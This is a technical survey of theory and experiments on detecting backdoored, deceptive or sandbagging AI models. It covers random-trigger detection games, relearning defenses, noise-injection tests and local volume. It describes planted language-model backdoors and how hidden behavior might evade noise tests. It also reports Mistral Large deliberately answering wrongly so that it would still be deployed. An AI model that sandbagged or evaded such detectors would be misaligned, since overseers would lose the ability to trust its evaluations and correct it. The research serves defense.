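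Suppose the attacker could see x* before choosing f. The attacker could then choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and remove that special case in f*, which would output 1 only on some other random string b. The two functions differ on two inputs, x* and b, so f* is valid unless ε is below 2/2^n. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, along with an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

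Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger x* is chosen at random. The trigger therefore almost certainly differs from f's special string, so f outputs 0 on x* and f* must output 1. The only function in the class that outputs 1 on x* is the one whose special string is x*. The defender can therefore flag every input on which the function outputs 1, and with 50-bit inputs this fails about once in 10^15 games.

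Drawing the trigger after both functions are chosen would make the game too easy for the defender. The functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the trigger would almost never be an input where they differ.

### The threshold

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible labeling of those inputs with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

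The class in the example has VC dimension 1 because it can label any single string 0 or 1, but none of its functions labels two strings 1. The class of all functions on n bits has VC dimension 2^n. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

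max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

and no more. The Θ stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of dε. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

One half of the proof gives the attacker a strategy. The attacker takes a set of d inputs that the class shatters, gives probability ε to each of d − 1 of them, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker sets f's labels on those d − 1 inputs by flipping fair coins. If the trigger is one of them, the attacker reverses only that label. A reversed fair coin flip is still fair, so f* looks exactly like another random f, and the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those games. If d is a million and ε is 1 in 10 million, no defender can win more than about 95% of the time.

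### Relearning and voting

The other half of the proof gives the defender a strategy. It adapts a voting algorithm for corrupted training sets from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022). The defender tries to predict what the original f would have output on the given input, and flags the input if the given function's output differs from the prediction.

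The defender may not have f, but the given function agrees with f almost everywhere. So the defender draws m − 1 random inputs from D, labels them with the given function, and learns from those examples. A 1994 algorithm by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth uses m − 1 examples to predict the label of a new random input, with an error rate of at most d/m for any distribution.

More examples make the prediction more accurate, but they also make it more likely that f* differs from f on at least one of them. With m − 1 examples, that chance is at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance below one in five.

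A one-in-five chance of contamination is still too high, so the defender repeats the procedure r times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. Contamination is independent across repetitions, so the probability that a quarter or more of them are contaminated is at most e^(−r/200). With 2,000 repetitions, that is less than 0.005%.

Voting reduces the learning algorithm's own mistakes less, because the algorithm may get a hard input wrong every time. The proof bounds these mistakes with an averaging argument. If the average error rate over all inputs is d/m, then at most a fraction 2d/m of inputs have an error rate of one half or more, and at most 4d/m have an error rate of a quarter or more. The defender therefore raises a false alarm with probability at most 2d/m, and misses a trigger with probability at most 4d/m plus the small chance of too much contamination. The average of these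 two bounds is about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

For a class with VC dimension 10^6 and an ε of 10^(−9), m is 200 million and each relearned predictor errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. The defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time and misses at most 2% of triggers, which gives a failure bound of 1.5%. If ε is 10^(−7), m falls to 2 million and the guaranteed error rate rises to 50%, no better than random guessing. The failure bound of 15dε is then 1.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Relearning therefore catches rarer misbehavior more easily, even though sampling is less likely to find it.

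The proof uses the randomness of the trigger in one step. The error rate d/m is an average over inputs from D for a fixed f. The referee draws x* from D after f is fixed, so the trigger is like any other input from D, and the relearned predictor has the same error rate on it. An attacker who could pick x* would pick an input on which learning fails.

### What the guarantee is worth in practice

The coin flip makes half of the defender's inputs triggers, but almost no inputs are triggers in real use, so a 1% false alarm rate is far too high. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10 million for the same class, the proof needs an ε of about 10^(−14).

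Large language models also have far more than a million parameters. If the VC dimension is 10^12, the 1.5% bound requires an ε of 10^(−15). A service that answers a billion queries a day, all drawn from D, would receive such a trigger by chance about once in 2,700 years. For a model of that size, the theorem covers only triggers that appear because someone sends them or because circumstances change, and these triggers are the least likely to resemble a random draw from D.

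The Alignment Research Center replies that VC bounds for neural networks are notoriously weak. Networks learn far better than the bounds guarantee, and a defense that works by learning would benefit equally. The center also gives a reason to expect a small ε. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a model that misbehaved much more often than 1/d would have done so during training, which would have removed the behavior. This is plausible for behavior that training penalizes, but it gives only a rough bound and assumes the misbehavior was detected during training.

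### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defense that requires no relearning. The defender picks a random function h from the neighborhood of the given function and flags the input if the two functions disagree on it.

Write |h − g| for the probability that h and g differ on a random input from D, and let P be a prior, meaning a distribution over the class that the defender fixes in advance. Given a function g, the defender picks h with probability proportional to

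P(h) · e^(−m|h − g|).

Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. A larger m keeps h closer to g. The neighborhood should be small enough that its functions mostly agree with f, but large enough that it hardly matters whether f or f* is at its center.

Since f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, moving the center from one to the other changes the probability of each h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). If m is 1/ε, the factor is e^2, or about 7.4. The chance that h gets f's label wrong on x* is therefore at most 7.4 times what it would have been with f at the center. This bound holds for every input, so it holds even if an attacker tailors f* to x*. With f at the center, x* is an ordinary random input, so the chance of error, averaged over x*, is the distance between h and f. With a suitable prior, the overall failure probability is at most a constant times dε·log(1/(dε)), only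 a logarithmic factor worse than relearning.

This strategy needs only one random function, while the other needs thousands of relearned ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding Gaussian noise to the given network's weights, which would avoid training from scratch. They prefer this strategy for real backdoors partly because the neighborhoods of f and f* are so similar. The test does not depend much on which function is the original, so it might even catch a fault in f itself.

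In another version, the original function comes from a known distribution instead of from the attacker, who still chooses f* after seeing the trigger. The neighborhood then only has to be accurate on average over that distribution. If the defender uses that distribution as the prior, the failure probability is at most e^(2mε)·H/m, where H is the entropy of the labels that a random f gives to m random inputs. H measures how unpredictable these labels are together, and it can't exceed the entropy of the distribution over functions.

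That can be a large improvement. If the distribution has an entropy of 10,000 nats (about 14,000 bits), then with ε = 10^(−7) and m = 10^7, the failure bound is about 0.7%. At the same ε, the voting bound for a class of VC dimension 10^6 gave no guarantee. The bound improves because entropy gives little weight to functions that rarely arise, while VC dimension takes into account everything the class could compute. Whether gradient descent produces functions as if drawn from some such distribution is a separate, empirical question.

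A defender who knows nothing about how f arose can still check whether the method is likely to work on the given function. Christiano and colleagues show that if functions from the given function's neighborhood rarely disagree with it, then the neighborhood of f is also accurate, up to a small factor.

### Detection in a reasonable time

The algorithm of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, so the threshold theorem doesn't provide a usable detector. In practice, the defender needs one that runs in polynomial time.

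Under learning theory's standard definition, a class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labeled examples of any function in the class, drawn from any distribution, to produce a predictor that is very probably accurate on nearly all inputs. Polynomially many examples determine any polynomial-size Boolean circuit well enough to predict its output, but the general algorithm for doing so takes exponential time, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, are about as expressive as neural networks.

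If a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can use the learner in the voting strategy to detect triggers in polynomial time. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can detect triggers in the class of all polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than by guessing, even when the trigger is random.

Many classes lie between these extremes, and some are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues first prove this with an artificial class of 2^n functions whose outputs are all random. Any two functions differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. Learning the class is infeasible because the outputs have no pattern. In their second version, each function may contain one explicit exception, which gives the attacker a valid f* to choose. The defender only has to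 check whether the given input is the exception.

The paper's more natural example is the decision tree. It tests one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after testing k different bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them.

For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the defender follows the given input to its leaf and flags the input if that leaf receives at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, which means that reaching it takes 17 or more tests. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that rare, together they would receive at most 1% of inputs, so at most 1% of harmless inputs cause a false alarm.

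The method catches triggers because, when ε is small, x* usually reaches a leaf of f* that few inputs reach. The trees f and f* give different outputs on x*, and each tree's output is constant within a leaf, so they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*. The probability of reaching both leaves is therefore at most ε, and it is at least the product of the leaves' separate probabilities. With 99% probability, x* reaches a leaf of f that receives more than 1 in 100,000 inputs. If ε is below 10^(−10), the leaf of f* must then receive fewer than 1 in 100,000, and the defender flags it.

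The test takes about as long as running the tree once, which is far less time than learning the tree would take, and it never runs the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it examines how the function computed this particular output. But their proof requires the input bits to be independent, and the bits of real text or images are not independent.

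### A formula with no unusual gates

Thomas Read found a formula on which one possible extension of the method, from trees to formulas built of AND and OR gates, fails. The extension looks for a gate receiving a combination of inputs that it almost never receives otherwise, because a trigger sets off something unusual and might produce such a combination.

The original function is x_n AND x_(n−1), which uses only the last two bits. The altered function also outputs 1 when the first n − 1 bits are all 1, so it differs from the original on a single input, n − 1 ones followed by a zero. If the attacker writes this condition directly, one gate checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1. That gate outputs 1 with probability 1/2^(n−1), so the test catches it.

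Read's version spreads the condition over a chain of gates that computes a running value v. It starts with v = x_1, and then for each bit x_k from x_2 to x_(n−1) it replaces v with

(v OR (x_n AND x_k)) AND x_k.

If x_n is 0, v stays 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1, which becomes unlikely as the chain goes on. If x_n is 1, v copies the latest bit, so it is 1 about half the time. On random inputs, each gate therefore receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. It is rare for v to still be 1 late in the chain while x_n is 0, but no gate receives both of those values directly.

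Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before looking for rare patterns, since the direct version of the same function reveals the trigger. Nobody has a general method for doing this. The example also suggests that monitoring a neural network one neuron at a time could miss a trigger, because every neuron can be in an ordinary state while the combination is very unusual.

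### Whether real triggers are random

Christiano and colleagues devised the game as a model of deceptive alignment. D represents the training distribution, f a fully cooperative model and f* a deceptive one. The researchers acknowledge that the random trigger is the flaw in this analogy, because a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning, and therefore on its architecture and training data.

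Suppose a model misbehaves once it reads about events later than its training data. No sample from the training distribution mentions those events. The relearned predictors could be wrong on every such input without raising their average error, so the d/m bound doesn't limit their error on these inputs. Their votes would depend on how they happen to generalize.

Relearning may also reproduce the fault. The Alignment Research Center points out that if ordinary training on well-behaved examples produced a deceptive model once, training new models on similar examples may do so again. The new models would then match the suspect's output on the trigger, and the defender would accept it. Picking a simpler or more typical function nearby may not help either, because a general habit of pursuing goals could be simpler than the behavior the developers wanted.

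The game is too pessimistic in other respects, because nobody chooses the cooperative model or the training data to defeat a detector. The center keeps these worst-case assumptions because it doesn't know which weaker ones would be safe. Its theorem is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how hard it is to detect deceptive alignment.

An experiment with language models shows both the promise and the weakness of relearning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then looked for prompts on which the two models' activations differed. The reference model cannot learn the hidden behavior because none of the ordinary prompts triggers it.

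The researchers planted four backdoors of their own, one of which made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored between 7 and 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that came close to a trigger scored only 0.5 to 3.7 standard deviations above, but this was sometimes enough to hint at what the trigger was. When they trained the suspect model to hide the difference, the Harry Potter backdoor became less reliable.

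These results go beyond the theorem in one way, since the triggers were not random draws from D. But nobody chose them to exploit weaknesses in how the reference generalizes, which is what the random draw is supposed to rule out. Most of these models also had a clean relative from which to start the reference. A commenter on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, raised the harder case in which the suspect and the reference both censor the same topic. The difference then cancels and the method finds nothing. Using several references doesn't solve this if they all inherited the fault from a common source.

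### Other constraints on the attacker

Something has to replace the random trigger if the game is to model deceptive alignment, and the Alignment Research Center proposes four alternatives.

The first is to require that the original function f be learned from a dataset, which ties f to something the defender can examine. If the attacker may also corrupt part of the dataset, this becomes the problem of data poisoning.

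Another option is to let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This is closer to a model that defects only on particular evidence, but the center doesn't say which conditions would make detection possible.

The center also suggests limiting the attacker's computation. On its own, this can't break the symmetry between f and f*, because picking two functions that differ on one input and swapping their roles takes almost no computation. It might help when combined with a random trigger, because an attacker with limited time can only use distributions that an efficient program can sample from. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) constructs a class that is efficiently learnable on all such distributions but not on arbitrary ones, given a cryptographic assumption and one further conjecture. Since efficient learning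 yields efficient detection, a defender could protect that class against the limited attacker.

The last proposal is to show the defender the attacker's computation, since developers can record a whole training run. This is the most realistic of the four proposals, and it may help because the attacker who defeats every efficient detector for general circuits relies on a secret key. A defender who saw the key could easily spot the trigger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 status report by one of the center's researchers, calls for monitoring training for this reason, noting each new structure as training adds it to the weights, before anything can obscure it. But ordinary training has no single key to look for, and the report describes the tools for identifying such structure as half-baked.

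Other researchers let the attacker choose any trigger but assume that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a calculator that gets a few unknown sums wrong. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number r, has the calculator add x + r and y − r, repeats this with new values of r, and takes the most common answer. This works even if an attacker has corrupted the sum x + y, because the calculator receives random-looking questions and answers most of them correctly.

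The same method works for polynomials over a finite number system. Suppose the correct function is a polynomial of degree k in many variables, and the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs. The user draws a random line through the input of interest and queries the model at k + 1 other points on it. Each point is uniformly random, so all the answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Along the line, the function is a polynomial of degree k in one variable, so k + 1 correct values determine it, including its value at the original input. For a quadratic, the method works even if the model is wrong on one input in nine, a far higher error rate than the voting strategy can tolerate for a large class.

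The user draws the only randomness here, after the attacker has committed to a model, so the doubtful assumption is the one about the correct answers. A 2024 result by Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and others extends the method to functions on real numbers that are close to linear or polynomial, but Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. Some methods for removing backdoors have a related requirement, that the classifier was well behaved before the attacker changed it, and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) examines how to train such a classifier efficiently.

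### The open questions in late 2026

Christiano and colleagues left several questions open, and the main ones still appear unanswered as of early December 2026. They see finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable as a central challenge. Decision trees are not a confirmed example, since it is unknown whether they are efficiently learnable from random examples. The UK AISI lists the same challenge among its problems for outside researchers.

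One candidate is the class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth. This class is not efficiently learnable if a certain problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard, but whether it is efficiently defendable is unknown. Another open conjecture is that the artificial class of random functions has a counterpart whose functions can be computed quickly, assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

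There has been little progress on mechanistic defenses for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center calls the general goal mechanistic anomaly detection, which means recognizing that a model produced a good-looking output for a different reason than usual. According to the center's 2026 status report, nobody has managed to state this goal as a precise conjecture, and the center has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that when a model fails, nobody can currently tell from its activations that something has gone wrong.

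## Random noise in the weights

In one defense that Christiano and colleagues proposed, the defender tests a suspect network by adding Gaussian noise to its weights, which approximates a random nearby function. Noise can also be an assumption about how the weights arose, as in smoothed analysis, where an adversary picks the weights and random noise then perturbs them. This assumption is useful if it rules out the networks that are hardest to analyze. The test doesn't depend on the assumption, but it works only if hidden behavior reacts to noise differently from ordinary behavior.

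### Learning a network after nature perturbs it

In the game with a random trigger, anyone who can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples can also efficiently detect triggers in functions from that class. Worst-case networks are too hard to learn, so the next question is whether a little noise in the weights makes them learnable. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, state the problem as follows.

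1. An adversary picks a network's weights and biases, none larger than B. (A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs.)
2. Nature adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every weight and bias.
3. The learner receives random inputs from a distribution D, each with the perturbed network's output.
4. With probability at least 3/4, the learner must return a function whose mean squared error on inputs from D is at most some target δ.

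An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in B, 1/δ, 1/τ and the size of the network. As in Spielman and Teng's work on linear programs, the adversary acts before the noise is added and cannot react to it.

### Networks with one hidden layer

For shallow networks with Gaussian inputs, the noise is enough. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, studied networks of the form

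f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m hidden units has a direction w, a bias b and an output weight a. A unit outputs zero unless w·x + b is positive, a rule known as ReLU. Even these networks are probably hard to learn if the directions can be arbitrary.

The algorithm estimates averages of the network's output multiplied by Hermite polynomials of the input. For polynomials of degree k, these averages form a table with k indices. The table is a weighted sum with one term per unit, and the term for a unit with direction w lists all products of k entries of w. The algorithm must then split the sum into its terms. When k = 2, the table is a matrix, and many different sets of directions can produce the same matrix. When k is 3 or more, the split is unique under mild conditions, and a known algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

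The main condition is that the directions are non-degenerate, which in the simplest case means that no direction is a combination of the others. If two units point the same way, their terms merge and the algorithm cannot separate them. An adversary could arrange this, but random noise in the weights almost certainly undoes it. With noise, the method can even handle more units than inputs. For 100 inputs, the theorem covers about 5,000 units with one choice of k and about 170,000 with a higher k, which takes longer to run.

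Biases cause a further difficulty, because the weight of a unit's term depends on the unit's bias and is zero for some biases. With k = 4, for example, a unit with a bias of exactly 1 or −1 contributes nothing to the table. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by using two consecutive values of k, since no bias makes the weight zero in both tables.

The algorithm still doesn't recover units with a large negative bias. If w has length 1 and b is −6, the unit is active on about one Gaussian input in a billion, so a million examples have only a 0.1% chance of including such an input. The algorithm approximates the combined effect of these units with a linear function, which keeps the average error small because they are almost never active. But a hidden behavior might look just like one of these units, and noise in the weights doesn't make it any more visible in the examples.

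The relearned network lacks the rare unit, but this doesn't hinder runtime detection by relearning, because the relearned network disagrees with the suspect network when the unit becomes active. Static detection can miss the hidden behavior even if it accurately learns what the network does on average. An auditor with the weights could read the bias of −6 directly, at least in a network this shallow.

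### Deeper networks

The positive results cover only networks with one hidden layer. Daniely and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm learns depth-3 ReLU networks with a ReLU at the output from Gaussian inputs, even after random noise perturbs the weights. Assuming directly that every weight matrix is non-degenerate doesn't help either.

The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches n secret random bits into n^s output bits, for instance 1,000 bits into a million when s is 2. It computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to k of the secret bits, where k stays constant as n grows. The rule is public, and so is the choice of which secret bits go into each output bit. Specifically, the proof assumes that for every s above 1, some rule produces bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random ones with an advantage of more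 than 1/3. One candidate rule has withstood all known attacks.

Daniely and colleagues build a network whose weights contain the secret bits. When an input encodes a choice of k positions, the network computes the corresponding output bit of the generator. A learner who could predict the network's output on new inputs could therefore predict new bits of the generator. Nobody can predict truly random bits, so the learner could distinguish the generator from a random source, which would break the assumption.

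The construction tolerates noise in the same way that digital circuits tolerate electrical noise, by leaving a margin between "off" and "on". The relevant neurons each receive at most −1 when they should all be off, and at least one of them receives 2 or more otherwise. With high probability, the noise shifts each neuron's input by no more than 1/2 on the relevant network inputs. The two bounds then become −1/2 and 3/2, so the network still makes the same decisions.

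In this construction, each weight changes by at most 1/10, while the weights can be as large as n³. The theorem rules out learners that run in time polynomial in 1/τ, but it doesn't show that the secret would survive noise large enough to matter in practice.

Daniely and colleagues also proved that networks of depth 2 are hard to learn when both the weights and the inputs are noisy, if the inputs are strings of mostly 1s before the noise is added. The favorable result for one hidden layer therefore depends on the inputs being truly Gaussian. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) had already shown that most networks whose weights are random from the start, for example drawn from a normal distribution, are hard to learn if the inputs can have any distribution. This result assumes that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute.

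### Detection is a different problem

All these results concern learning a network from examples of its behavior, while a static detector has access to the weights. In the depth-3 construction, the secret that makes learning hard is in the weights of a single layer. A detector also only has to find one fault or recognize one trigger, not reproduce the whole function. The game with a random trigger included a class of functions that is infeasible to learn but trivial to defend, so detection isn't necessarily hard when learning is. These theorems don't show whether smoothing the weights makes detection tractable in deep networks.

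It is also unclear where the noise would come from, since nothing normally perturbs the weights after training. Gradient descent is noisy, but later training steps can react to earlier noise. A developer could add independent noise before release, but the depth-3 construction suggests that a hidden function can be built to survive small amounts, and large amounts would damage the model's useful abilities.

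### Noise as a test for hidden abilities

The best-studied use of noise as a test is to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise should almost never make an honest model perform much better. A sandbagging model needs some mechanism to suppress its ability, and noise may break this mechanism before it breaks the ability.

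They added Gaussian noise to the weights at 100 increasing strengths, with five random draws, and measured accuracy each time. The improvement ratio is the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it. Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average ratio for honest models never exceeded 1.14. For sandbagging models it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models not used to train it.

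Most of these models were sandbagging because the prompt told them to, which makes the large ratios less impressive. A ratio of 10.3 means that the model originally got fewer than 10% of the questions right. On four-choice questions, noise that only made it guess at random would have raised its score to about 25%. Random guessing doesn't explain the ratios of 1.5 to 5 for sandbagging models on arithmetic problems that require a worked answer.

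In a more realistic arithmetic test, the prompt asked Mistral Large to do its best, but the files it read included a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6%, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers so that it would still be deployed. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right and never mentioned the incentive.

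The effect was much weaker on models trained to underperform in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the UK AI Security Institute and others. In the study's contest, a red team trained models to underperform on chosen tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team tried to identify them. The noise experiments came after the contest, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to underperform, as in the earlier work. On the two trained sandbaggers, the average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 on other tasks. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but it is smaller than the variation from task to task, so it would rarely be enough to decide an individual case.

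Taylor and colleagues also found that noise improved a model's performance roughly in proportion to how far it had fallen below that of the model it was trained from, with a correlation of 0.74. The pattern was similar with and without the password, so noise can show that a model has unused ability, but not whether the model is withholding it deliberately. A targeted change to the weights worked far better than a random one. Training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model, though it sometimes improved honest models too.

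Fabien Roger, one of Tice's coauthors, got similarly mixed results by adding noise to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for a given input. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger reports that this noise made an ordinary model admit more often that it had copied a hint. Roger also tested a model trained to hide its mathematical ability behind a password. Noise did not improve its answers when it always chose its most likely next word, and with random sampling even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only slightly. Roger calls the results lukewarm and expects the most trouble with complex behaviors that unfold over many words. But a method that rarely works can still be useful when a correct answer is easy to check, because one success in 10,000 attempts may be enough to learn the secret.

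### Local volume

A more ambitious idea is to measure how much noise can be added to a model's weights before its behavior changes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures this with a model's local volume, which is the probability that a random initialization of the network would land in a certain region around the trained weights. The region includes every setting of the weights that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line while the outputs stay nearly the same. The limit is usually an average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, of 0.01 nats.

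The probabilities are extremely small. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 factors of ten per parameter.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and search along each one for the distance r at which the behavior changes too much. For ordinary geometric volume, a direction contributes in proportion to r^n, where n is the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, increasing r by 1% multiplies a direction's contribution by about 10^134,000. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in rare directions with large r, which random sampling misses, and the simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Using data the optimizer has already collected to choose directions raises the estimate, but nobody knows how close it is to the true volume.

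Local volume might reveal hidden behavior because it measures complexity. The smaller the volume, the more information it takes to specify the model's behavior. A model that behaves well but also contains a second strategy for rare occasions should need more information than one that only behaves well, even if the two behave identically on every input the auditor tries.

Scherlis and Belrose have some evidence for this from image classifiers. They trained one network normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate "poison" set. The second network had a smaller local volume, even when they measured it only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. But the second network generalized badly overall, a much larger defect than one rare trigger. Its volume was also larger than the normal network's for much of training, and became smaller only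 after about 30,000 steps.

EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, then tested it as a detector. The team first used POSER, a benchmark of language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. They took 25 random directions in weight space and scaled each until the outputs changed by a set amount, such as 0.01 nats. Misaligned models changed slightly less than aligned models under the same amount of noise, the opposite of what would happen if they were more fragile. The measure separated the two groups poorly, whether a larger or smaller change was treated as the sign of misalignment.

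Noise in the activations worked on the same models. When EleutherAI added large random vectors at the fifteenth layer, the misaligned models' outputs changed more than the aligned models' did, as POSER had reported. The two methods still disagreed when the team restricted the weight noise to that layer, and the team had no explanation for the difference.

In a second test, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to detect individual inputs on which a model was behaving anomalously. Treating inputs with a small local volume as anomalous scored 0.380, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A variant that compared each input's pattern of sensitivity with that of trusted inputs scored 0.572, and the best method based on activations scored 0.762. EleutherAI had no plans to continue this line of research.

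The score of 0.380 also suggests that small Gaussian noise in the weights is a poor substitute for the neighborhood in the theorem behind Christiano and colleagues' nearby-function defense. The defense works best if outputs on triggers are unusually sensitive to noise, but in this test the anomalous outputs tended to be less sensitive than normal ones. The result doesn't refute the theorem, which defines "nearby" by how often two functions disagree, not by the distance between their weights.

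Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, used much stronger activation noise to drown out the input, so that an image classifier's predictions depend only on the model. Classifiers with a backdoor then mostly predicted the class that the attacker wanted the trigger to produce, while clean ones spread their predictions more widely. Noise in the weights or inputs did not reveal this difference as clearly. The method needs no trigger, but it relies on the backdoor favoring one output, which a hidden behavior in a language model might not do.

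### Whether hidden behavior is fragile

Hidden behavior is plausibly fragile. It may depend on several steps, such as recognizing the situation and then overriding the normal response, and damage to any step would stop it. Ordinary training also rarely triggers the behavior, so it does little to make it robust.

But a rare behavior can still survive a lot of noise, as the secret in the depth-3 networks does. An attacker who expects a noise test could train the behavior to withstand it. Noise may also disrupt the ability that the tester wants to reveal more easily than the behavior that hides it, because solving a hard problem takes many steps that all have to work, while giving a wrong answer is easy. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be weaker on harder benchmarks for this reason.

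A model that is deliberately underperforming might detect the noise and take it as a sign that it is being tested. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect noise in their activations, but it does not report this for noise in their weights.

Sandbagging is also an unusually favorable case, because the evaluation triggers the misbehavior and the tester can see whether noise removes it. When the trigger is rare, the tester has only ordinary inputs, on which the behavior is absent, so the noise would have to switch it on, which is much harder than switching it off. To make the unit with a bias of −6 active on even one input in a thousand, noise would have to raise its bias to about −3, and noise that strong would badly disrupt the units the network needs for its ordinary work.

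## Randomness in the inputs and in the training data

The randomness can be in the data instead of the weights. The input distribution might shift slightly from natural causes, a user might add noise to each input, or most of the training examples might be drawn at random while an adversary picks the rest.

### Slightly random input frequencies

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for learning decision trees from random examples, even when every input bit is a fair coin flip. *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (Kalai and Teng, 2008) proves that such a method exists if each bit's probability of being 1 is shifted slightly at random.

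1. An adversary picks a decision tree and, for each of the n input bits, a probability that the bit is 1.
2. Nature shifts each probability by an independent random amount of at most c, such as 0.01.
3. The learner receives random inputs with the tree's outputs. The bits are independent and follow the shifted probabilities.
4. The learner must return a function that agrees with the tree on nearly all further inputs of this kind.

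A distribution with independent bits is a product distribution. For any fixed c, Kalai and Teng's algorithm succeeds with high probability in time polynomial in n, in the size of the tree, and in the accuracy required. They say the adversary has a trembling hand because it can fit the tree to the probabilities it picks but not to the shifted ones.

Parity functions show why the shift helps. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of k bits is their product. A tree needs 2^k leaves to compute it, so a tree of manageable size might compute the parity of ten bits out of 1,000. The learner has to find those ten among about 10^23 possible sets. When +1 and −1 are equally common, even nine of the ten relevant bits carry no information about the parity, so the learner can't find the ten by testing smaller sets.

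Now suppose every bit has mean μ. The covariance between the parity f and one relevant bit x₁ is

E[f·x₁] − E[f]·E[x₁] = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²).

In the first term, x₁ appears twice, and x₁² = 1, so only the product of the other k − 1 bits remains. For k ≥ 2, the covariance is zero if μ = 0 or the bits are constant, and nonzero otherwise. An irrelevant bit always has zero covariance. The learner can therefore test the 1,000 bits one at a time.

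At μ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.19 for k = 3 and 0.0015 for k = 10. An average over m samples has a random error of roughly 1/√m, so reducing the error to the size of the covariance takes about 30 samples for k = 3 and 470,000 for k = 10. Reliably identifying the relevant bits takes several times more samples.

A mean of 0.5 is a strong bias, since the bit is +1 three times out of four. In Kalai and Teng's own example, each bit's probability falls between 0.49 and 0.51, so its mean is between −0.02 and 0.02. Even at 0.02, the parity of three bits takes about 6 million samples and the parity of ten takes about 4 × 10^30. The theorem still holds because the longest parity that fits in a polynomial-size tree grows only as the logarithm of n, but the exponent of the polynomial is large. Kalai and Teng also note that shifts of only about 1/√n would probably leave the problem as hard as with fair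 coin flips.

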